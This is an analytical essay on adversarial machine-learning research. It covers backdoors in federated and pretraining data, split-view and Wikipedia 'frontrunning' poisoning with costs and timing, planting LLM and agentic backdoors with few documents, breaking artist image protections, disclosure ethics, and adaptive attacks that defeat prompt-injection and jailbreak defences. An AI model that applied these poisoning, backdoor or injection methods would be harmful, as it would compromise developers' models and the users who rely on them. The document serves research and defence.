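The strongest reason is that the reassuring results of Shejwalkar and colleagues don't cover backdoors. They note that flipping labels on compromised devices can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, although it doesn't affect overall accuracy even in an undefended system. Backdoors probably survive because they can involve inputs that honest clients rarely see, so those clients' updates do little to correct them. Shejwalkar and colleagues also cite an attack by Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues that planted a backdoor in a model for next-word prediction, the task Gboard performs,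 and worked more than 90% of the time against plain averaging.

Attacks may also become easier to run, since newer ones such as XFED (2026) need less coordination between compromised clients. But they don't reduce the cost of obtaining the phones, which is probably the larger obstacle.

An unlikely attack can still be worth guarding against. Suppose a successful attack on a bank's credit model would cost $100 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, which easily justifies capping the size of updates, but not a rule that makes the model noticeably worse every day. These numbers are invented. Better ones are hard to find because neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues, who both set out to describe practice, report an actual attack on a deployed federated system.

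This evidence weakens the case for studying attacks before defences. Researchers spent years breaking and repairing aggregation rules for attackers who control a fifth or more of the clients, yet the most practical defence for phones so far is a cap on the norm (length) of each update. Another attack on Krum under the same assumptions would be of little use to anyone running such a system. Some attack research was still necessary, because Shejwalkar and colleagues had to build stronger attacks to show that this simple defence was good enough. But researchers would have learned more, sooner, if they had first asked how many phones an attacker could afford to control. They still need to do this work for backdoors, starting with how well backdoors survive a norm cap when only one client in 10,000 is compromised.

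## Training data from the web: cheap poisoning and its repairs

Large image and language models learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker may need only a few cheap web addresses or a few hundred pages to poison them. Poisoning the model behind a phone keyboard, by contrast, requires access to phones. In 2023 researchers worked out what it would cost to tamper with ten well-known datasets, and six of those datasets now come with checks that can stop the cheapest method. In 2025 another team found that planting a simple backdoor in a language model takes far less poisoned data than earlier research had assumed, but they did not provide a defence.

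### Datasets that are lists of addresses

A collection of several billion pictures fills hundreds of terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules make it risky to distribute copies. The maintainers therefore often publish only an index of each picture's web address and caption. The LAION-5B index, for example, has five billion entries. People who want to train on the collection use a program to download the pictures from the original websites.

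People who download the images listed in a dataset's index may not receive what the maintainers saw, because the websites change while the index stays the same. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call an attack that exploits this difference "split-view poisoning". The simplest version uses domain names, which people rent. When the owner of a site stops paying, anyone can register the name and control every address in the index that uses it. The new holder can't change the captions, which are stored in the index, but can supply any picture to go with them.

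In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. Here are five of the ten:

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy | Pictures that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
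| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

(The shares for $1,000 are minimums, and the last column multiplies them by the size of the dataset.)

PubFig, the oldest dataset, has the largest percentage of its pictures exposed because more of its domains have lapsed. But an attacker who spent $1,000 on lapsed domains would control only about 190 pictures in PubFig, compared with more than 200,000 in LAION-400M. For LAION-400M, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 pictures. Even new datasets are vulnerable. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M for $1,000 on the day it was released, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile.

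The attacker also needs people to download the data after he takes over the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who asked for the pictures. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of their pictures from a dataset, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. By this strict standard, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. (They sent back an error message instead of pictures.)

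To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. An attacker could have bought the domains hosting those pictures for $1,000 in total but couldn't have written new captions, so the experiment used pictures whose captions already suited the attack. One version made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. Another made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90% of cases.

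Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned a dataset this way. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found none in LAION-400M and one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, which a domain trader was using to serve advertisements. At the time they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. However, at least 175 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed in some way, and they could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved.

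### Checking that a picture is still the same

The repair for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the downloader discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. Unlike the adversarial-example detectors that failed in 2017, this check doesn't depend on what the attacker's pictures look like. It works as long as the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker took over the domain.

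Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets, both Conceptual Captions collections and four from LAION, now come with hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

The check also throws away pictures that have changed for innocent reasons, since websites often resize, crop or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals from 2018. A strict downloader would lose the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what was still available, to keep out an attacker who could buy a few thousand for $1,000. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would save many of these pictures. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual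 hash matches, which brings back the problem of adversarial examples.

Hashes also protect a dataset only if people check them. PubFig and another collection of faces, FaceScrub, already had hashes, but almost none of the programs people used to download them checked the hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the 2023 paper had no hashes. The only maintainers to adopt the repair were some of those the researchers had contacted directly.

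### Wikipedia at a predictable hour

Attackers need a different method for Wikipedia, because they can't buy its domain and its editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes. But developers train on official snapshots of the English Wikipedia, which a program makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a false edit is in place when the program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the website a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack "frontrunning".

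The program copies articles in a fixed order and at nearly the same speed each time, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach article $i$:

$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the current snapshot's start time. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes this time. The term in brackets is how long the program took to reach the article last time. If that was five hours, the attacker should expect about five hours again.

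Such predictions are within an hour of the true time on average, and about 32% of reverted edits last longer than an hour. An attacker has to edit early enough to be included in the snapshot but late enough that nobody reverts the change first. With the best timing, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English articles would get into the snapshot. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. These estimates use conservative assumptions about timing but leave out bans and limits on editing speed, so nobody could really alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. The researchers did not test the attack on the live site because they thought it unethical to vandalise articles.

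The researchers proposed two repairs. First, Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Since vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average, a false edit would then miss the snapshot about 90% of the time, unless the attacker kept restoring it. Second, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, which would cut the share of vandalism that survives from about 50% to 10%. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, and the researchers later sent Wikimedia both proposals.

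Hashes and delays do little to protect a general web crawl such as Common Crawl, which supplies most of the text in many language-model datasets. Nobody has a trusted original of the crawled pages to compare with, and no editors review them.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents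 into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

They chose a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the phrase and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the phrase. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant the output had visibly deteriorated.

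The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on all four sizes of model and raised perplexity by more than 200. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model didn't protect the largest one.

Earlier work on poisoning language models had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The two ways of counting compare as follows:

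| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

The 0.1% assumption overstates the attacker's work by a factor of 29 for the smallest model and about 620 for the largest, and the factor keeps growing in proportion to the training text. It also made large models look safer than small ones, since 155,000 documents are much harder to plant than 7,000. If the number of documents needed stays at 250, large models are the easier target, because their developers collect more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to put the same few documents.

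A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model has learned about that phrase. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the dataset included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

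The percentage of poisoned data does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with various shares of random poison and measured how well the models predicted clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Diluting the poison with clean data therefore helps against general sabotage, but apparently not against a backdoor.

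### Harder backdoors and later training

The 250 documents planted a very simple behaviour in models that are small by current standards. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Companies also train models further before release to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which may remove a backdoor.

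Souly and colleagues tried a simple version of such training on the German backdoor. Between 50 and 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. These results are encouraging, but the examples corrected exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not have the right examples.

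Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor survived more realistic training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. All the later training used clean data. The largest model issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

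In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 tries worked. A result of 92.7% is compatible with a single-try success rate as low as 8%, which is still alarming for an agent that many people use many times a day.

But 0.1% of that training text was about 500,000 documents, which is a lot to plant. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the backdoor with the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents did. So nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for a harmful backdoor that survives later training. The 1.4% success rate could be due to the harder task, the later training or both.

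### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish it and hope it gets there, which Anthropic argues was always a bigger obstacle than the number of documents needed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often poison posted as comments on other people's web pages would reach the training data. They simulated this on stored pages and posted nothing on real sites.

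Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. Multiplied together:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So a comment aimed at a random page would have about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

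The attacker could cut the number of attempts in this calculation by a factor of about 30 by skipping pages without comments. But the calculation is also too optimistic for him, because 250 surviving comments would contain far less poison than Souly's 250 documents. Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some sites would also block automated posting.

Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite the training text, as some developers now do. Rewriting removed poison made of gibberish, the kind Souly and colleagues had used, but kept about two thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose.

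Their poisoned comments did influence models, but the effect mostly did not last. They trained models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor, which worked better in larger models even after clean training. The difference may arise because other text the model sees conflicts with a false opinion about Boeing but not with a rare trigger, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

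### Defences against a few hundred documents

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, divides defences against poisoning into those that work before, during and after training. Before training, a developer can filter out suspicious documents, but this is difficult because an attack needs so few of them. If 100 poisoned documents are too few and 250 are enough, a filter that catches 60% will stop an attacker who plants 250. The filter has to catch 96% if the attacker plants 2,500, and 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000. Planting more documents takes little effort, while each improvement in the filter is harder than the last.

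Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These ideas are sensible but untested. Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data, so they would rather check what an agent does. An agent with a backdoor still has to issue the harmful command, and a sandbox or a request for human approval can block that command whatever the trigger was. These checks wouldn't help against a backdoor that only changes what a model writes.

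### What the attack research contributed

PubFig included hashes before anyone described split-view poisoning, so defenders didn't need the attack to invent the repair. But they lacked a reason to use it until Carlini and colleagues showed that the attack cost $60 and that people were still downloading the data. Carlini and colleagues point out that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed an attacker could change the training data, and studied what he could do with that ability. Research on federated learning had made a similar assumption about phones.

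The 2025 study also used a known attack, and its contribution was to count the documents the attack needs. This modestly supports the design claim, because a developer who prepares for an attacker with 0.1% of the data may build a defence that misses one with 250 documents. It supports the priority claim much less, because another paper showing that a backdoor is possible would add little, while nobody has yet tested the proposed filters on a large model against an attacker who knows about them.

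Poisoning also changes the order in which attacker and defender act, and much of the case for attack-first research depends on that order. Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gives defenders an advantage, because the attacker has to choose his documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. The advantage is only partial, since an attacker can test his text against filters that developers have already published, as Graf and colleagues assume he will. But he can't revise a page that a crawler has already copied, and a developer can search that copy years later with methods that didn't exist when the attacker wrote it.

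## Image protection for artists: a dispute over publishing attacks

A poisoner can't revise data once someone has copied it, which helps model developers but hurts artists. The best-known tools for stopping AI models from copying an artist's style poison the pictures the artist posts online. In 2024 researchers showed that copiers could get round these tools with ordinary software. The tools' makers accepted much of the result but still defended imperfect protection, and one of the researchers responded with a general rule for when to publish an attack.

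### How Glaze works

Anyone with a few pictures by an artist can fine-tune an image model to produce new ones in the same style. Artists say this costs them commissions, and the law offers little help because copyright protects specific expression but not style, as the University of Cambridge noted in 2025. In March 2023 Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released Glaze, free software that makes such fine-tuning less successful. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it works:

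1. Glaze compares the artwork's style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain and picks one as a target. A target too close to the artist's own style would protect little, and one too far away would leave visible marks.
2. A style-transfer model repaints the artwork in the target style, mostly keeping the colours and composition.
3. Glaze alters the original slightly, so that a neural network responds to it much as it does to the repainted version.

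The last step looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_T) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,\, x+\delta) \le p$$

Here $x$ is the artwork, $x_T$ is the repainted version, and $\Phi$ is the network that turns a picture into a list of features. $d$ measures how different two pictures look to people, and the artist chooses $p$, the limit on that difference. The result is an adversarial example, much like those that fool image classifiers. The Glaze website shows a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but resembles a Jackson Pollock to a model. A model trained on such pictures produces something between the two styles.

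The same group later released Nightshade, which targets companies that train general models on pictures without permission. People have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

### Attack and defence as roles

Glaze is a form of poisoning, so for the person training the model, the artist is the attacker and software that removes Glaze's changes to the images is a defence. Zhao has also described Glaze this way, telling the University of Chicago that it comes back "to attack the model". *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes its tool as a poisoning attack. Research on art protection usually reverses these roles, treating the artist as the defender and the copier as the attacker.

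Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, had already made this point about facial recognition. A system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against masks works against both. They consider several attacks desirable. Photographers can alter pictures of a demonstration so that software doesn't identify the people in it. People who suspect that a company trained a model on their faces can test whether their pictures were in the training data, which may help them sue.

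They also imagine an arms race in which protesters wear masks, the state gets better at recognising covered faces, the protesters turn to specially patterned clothes and glasses, and the state switches to identifying people by their walk or irises. They admit the story is speculative, but it isn't needed for their main point, which is that publishing a defence can hurt people too, if those people have good reason to resist the system it protects. They want vendors to refuse to harden systems for clients who would use them against protesters, though they concede that voluntary rules have worked badly for spyware.

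*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes a way to make the autoencoder in image models more robust. The improved autoencoder also withstood Glaze, a tool artists use to protect their work from imitation. The paper would usually be classed as defence research, but its result leaves artists worse off.

### The 2024 study

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. They assumed that the copier has only protected pictures. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures, first without trying to get round the protection and then with four methods for doing so.

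Paid online raters compared pairs of new images, one from a model trained on an artist's protected art and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. They judged which image better matched the artist's style and, separately, which looked better. The success rate is the share of votes for the image from the model trained on protected art. At 50% the protection makes no difference, and near 0% it works very well.

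Raters preferred the image made from Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, even when the copier made no attempt to get round the protection. The designers' evaluation implied at most 10%. They had reported that copying succeeded for 6% of protected pictures and failed for 4% of unprotected ones, and a rater should prefer the image made from protected art only if one of those things happened. Hönig and colleagues think the difference arose because their standard training script differed slightly from the designers'. Artists cannot choose a copier's script, so a protection that depends on it is of little use to them.

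With the best of the four methods, the median success rate was above 40% for every tool. It was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. The contemporary figure matters because Shan, Wu and colleagues had objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that an earlier attack did little against artists who were not already famous.

Hönig and colleagues describe their best results as indistinguishable, on average, from copies of unprotected art. This overstates the result for any single method, since raters preferred even the best method's copies to copies of unprotected art only 43% of the time. A copier who tried all four methods and kept the best image did at least as well as one with unprotected art. However, the best of four images would beat a single image of the same average quality about 80% of the time, so this comparison shows what a patient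 copier can achieve, but not that the protection had no effect.

The raters were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed differences that the raters missed, although most people who buy art are not artists either. The study also tested the styles of only ten artists, which is too few to show which styles are safe, and the protection varied a great deal between them.

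The study is good evidence for the test claim. Glaze and Mist had both claimed to withstand methods much like these, but small variations got past them, as happened with many of the image-classifier defences.

### Later tests and updates

Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study, and Hönig and colleagues found that it did not stop their methods either. The Glaze team then released version 2.1, with changes aimed at the new attack. The current version, Glaze 2.2, supports newer graphics cards, and the team made no new claim about robustness when announcing it.

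*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different attack that detects and removes the changes made by such tools. It detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade, with no false positives on untreated ones. Detection alone might suit many artists, since a company that recognises a poisoned picture may leave it out of the training data. Removal hurts them, and the paper shows that LightShed can remove the changes made by Glaze as well as Nightshade. In July 2026 the Glaze website still listed only two known attacks, neither of them LightShed.

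Newer protections have similar weaknesses. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, tested six methods other than Glaze on 300 artworks. They set a threshold at the point where five raters judged that about half of the copies had lost the style or become too distorted to use, and counted artworks that passed it as protected. Against the best attack from the 2024 study, the best protection at its strongest setting kept only 47% to 55% of the artworks above the threshold, depending on the measure. They scored the copies automatically, which Hönig and colleagues consider unreliable for judging style. Still, if the figures are roughly right, protection helps somewhat against a known attack, but artists can't rely on it.

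### Carlini's rule

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2024 study, has broken many other published defences. By his account, Zhao had criticised him on a public chat server with 15,000 members and believed he didn't care about improving security. Carlini (2024) responded in *Why I attack* by explaining how he decides when to publish.

Carlini places flaws on a scale from patchable to unpatchable. A flaw is patchable if the people who run the system can fix it and the fix prevents further harm. The standard example is a flaw in a website, because the owner can fix it for everyone at once. Whoever finds such a flaw should tell the owner privately and wait before publishing. Carlini gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw that let him extract training data from ChatGPT, and he told dataset maintainers about expired domains before he published an attack that used them.

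His example of an unpatchable flaw is a break of AES, a widely used encryption standard. People could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had already downloaded files encrypted with AES could read them. Private warnings would do little to protect those files, and people would encrypt more files with the broken cipher while the finder waited, so the finder should publish at once.

Carlini argues that Glaze is effectively unpatchable, because a copier can download an artist's protected pictures today, wait for someone to find an attack, and then train on them. An update protects only pictures posted afterwards. He concludes that publishing an attack as early as possible is strictly better, because more artists rely on the broken protection every day. He and his colleagues did show Zhao's group a draft first, mainly so that the group could check it for errors.

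### The tool makers' reply

In its response to the study, the Glaze team thanked the researchers for disclosing the attack responsibly and confirmed that the attack greatly weakened version 1 of Glaze. It objected that the attack often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art. It later added that the researchers' own code produced better images than the version the team had first tested, which weakens the objection somewhat.

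The main disagreement is whether imperfect protection is worth having. The team compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which people find useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It argues that artists know the struggle is ongoing and will treat their pictures again when an update appears.

The comparison with spam filters holds for new pictures but not for old ones. An updated spam filter checks all the mail that arrives afterwards, so a spammer gains nothing from having kept last year's messages. But a copier who kept last year's pictures can still use them. Hönig and colleagues point out that replacing a picture online doesn't help if an archive holds the earlier copy.

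A better argument for partial protection is that it makes copying more expensive. Nightshade's makers said in a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024) that they aimed to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data. They also warned that the tool was unlikely to stay effective over long periods. Their colleague Shawn Shan, lead author of the papers on both tools, told The Markup (2023) that artists have so little power that any tool would help them. If the aim is to raise costs, a tool can be useful even though skilled people can defeat it, and publishing an attack does harm by lowering those costs again. That harm is probably the strongest objection to Carlini's rule, though the Glaze team doesn't raise it in its reply.

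### Who is harmed, and by what

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that security research can itself cause harm, for instance by giving malicious people new methods. In this case, publication and silence affect different artists:

| Artists | If researchers publish | If they stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Those with protected pictures already online | More copiers learn what works | Their pictures stay protected until copiers work it out |
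| Those who would hold pictures back if they knew | They can avoid the risk | They post pictures they can't recall |
| Those who would post anyway | They lose some protection | They keep it for a while |

Publication can hurt the first and last groups, so it isn't strictly better. Under Carlini's rule, nearly all the damage from an unpatchable flaw counts as already done, but an old picture is safe from a copier who doesn't know how to exploit the flaw.

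One of his own examples also suggests that whether a flaw can be patched isn't the only consideration. As a student he found a flaw in his university's enrolment system that would have let him change other students' records. It was easy to fix in principle, but everyone who had built the system had left. He kept quiet for four years, partly because students could not stop using the system, so a warning would not have helped them. Artists have more choice, because they can post fewer pictures, but many need to show their work to find customers.

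The harm done by publishing an attack depends on how soon copiers would find one themselves. Suppose 10,000 protected pictures are online and artists add 100 a day. If copiers would find an attack in 30 days anyway, publishing it deprives the first 10,000 pictures of only a month of protection, while withholding it means artists post another 3,000 pictures in the false belief that the protection will last. If copiers would need ten years, publication deprives the first 10,000 pictures of ten years of protection, and many artists would prefer that the attack be withheld.

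The evidence suggests that copiers would not have waited long for a working attack. IMPRESS, the earlier attack that Zhao's group had criticised, appeared in 2023, and Hönig and colleagues found its main idea sound. The strongest 2024 methods used only techniques that existed before the protection tools did. Other teams have since published further attacks, including one in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026). These later discoveries were not all independent, since the teams could read each other's work, and researchers are more skilled than most copiers. The 30% result for Glaze is stronger evidence because it required no discovery. A copier with a standard script would sometimes have succeeded without knowing that the pictures were protected.

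Zhao's group keeps Glaze's code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, but Hönig and colleagues bypassed its protection using only the released program. The closed code did hinder other researchers. *StyleGuard* (2025), which presents a newer protection, had to rebuild Glaze from its published description before comparing the two.

On balance, publishing the 2024 result was probably right, mainly because the attack was so easy to find. Publication also corrected some advice about the tool. According to the Glaze website, Glaze is not a permanent solution but does withstand some simple edits. Hönig and colleagues found that one of those edits weakens it significantly.

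Researchers can also publish a result without making the attack code public. The LightShed team announced its findings widely but gives its code only to researchers who ask for it. This warns artists while making the attack a little harder to copy. Restricting the code would help less with an attack as simple as the best one from 2024, because a short description of it is nearly as useful as the code.

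Kang and colleagues' software gives artists a more specific warning by estimating, before they post a picture, whether any of the six protections would hold. By one measure of style, 33% of the pictures it warned about stayed protected against the best 2024 attack, compared with 74% of the others. Kang and colleagues could train it to make these predictions only because Hönig and colleagues had published the attack.

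## Language models: re-tested defences and automated attack research

Most of the language-model defences that outsiders have re-tested failed in much the same way as Glaze and the image-classifier defences. In October 2025 one team got past twelve of them, most in more than 90% of attempts. Designs that limit what a deceived model can do have held up better, but they make an assistant less useful. AI agents have also begun to do some of the attackers' work, for a few dollars per defence.

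Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both forms of evasion. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider places in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues chose twelve recent defences that work in different ways. Some change the wording of the prompt to keep the model on its task, and some train the model on known attacks. Others use a separate detector to check the model's input or output. The last two run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with a different request. If the model still takes the same action, the instruction to take it probably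 came from the material the model was reading.

The attackers all worked in a loop, proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping what worked and trying again. The team built three automated attackers. One followed gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success. The third was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the best attempts so far. The team also recruited over 500 human attackers through an online contest. For each defence, the researchers used whichever attack they expected to work best.

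| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Wording of the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
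| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | every trial |

Designers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. Against the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers in the table are not necessarily comparable, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The field has no common test, and they mostly followed each paper's own procedure. Against StruQ, an attack succeeded if the model printed a particular phrase, which is a very different task from making an assistant misuse someone's account. PIGuard's 71% may therefore reflect the difficulty of its test or a better detector.

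The automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios where the team compared it with the contestants, who succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. For image classifiers, though, a short program finds adversarial examples far better than any person could. Text is harder to search because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. One well-known gradient method needs about 256,000 queries to the model to optimise a string of 20 tokens.

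Adversarial training has been so hard to copy for language models partly because running a strong attack inside every training step would be very slow. Nasr and colleagues compare the three trained defences in their study to image classifiers that were trained on weak or ready-made attacks and also failed against new ones.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

A fixed test set is a list of attacks that worked on some earlier model. A defence can pass it by recognising the wording of those attacks, which a real attacker can change. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for prompt injection. They gave a language model six rounds to improve on known attacks. The model received only the success rate of each attempt, with no information about which defence was in place.

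Even this cheap attacker did much better than the fixed attacks. On an assistant running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive ones succeeded 28.0% of the time. The rate against another filter, DataFilter, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. If one treats these results like the spam-filter example, the fixed test puts PIGuard's robustness at no more than 100%, AutoDojo lowers that to 72%, and the 71% success rate in Nasr's study lowers it to 29%. (The last two studies used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough.)

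The 28.0% success rate also understates the worst case. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker extra information, including PIGuard's scores, the rate fell to 23.4%. They think the attacker focused on getting past the filter and wrote attacks that no longer persuaded the assistant. An attack that does worse with more information is failing to find weaknesses, as happened with the image defences that hid their gradients.

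Fixed tests can also make a defence look effective when the model itself is resisting the attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed injections only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to it would have looked nearly perfect. A low attack success rate can come with a large loss of usefulness. In tests without attacks, DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its tasks on its own but only 54.4% when PIGuard filtered the text it read, because the filter also removed harmless text that the assistant needed.

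### Does it matter what an attack costs?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, and one could object that this ignores cost. Few real attackers will train a model to get past one company's filter, and a defence that makes attacks expensive may be worth having even if a determined expert can beat it.

They reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, and that how much effort it takes to break them is a separate question. They accept that a defence may rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does. Breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone can obtain, but an attacker can buy a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

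That is a good answer to a designer who claims near-zero attack success, but AutoDojo's cheap attacker is probably a better guide for a company deciding whether to install a filter. Ma and colleagues also complain that the attacks in Nasr's study often relied on people, which makes them hard to repeat. PIGuard stopped most of the cheap attacks, so the attacker's costs do matter, but a 28% success rate is still high. Nasr and colleagues think that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

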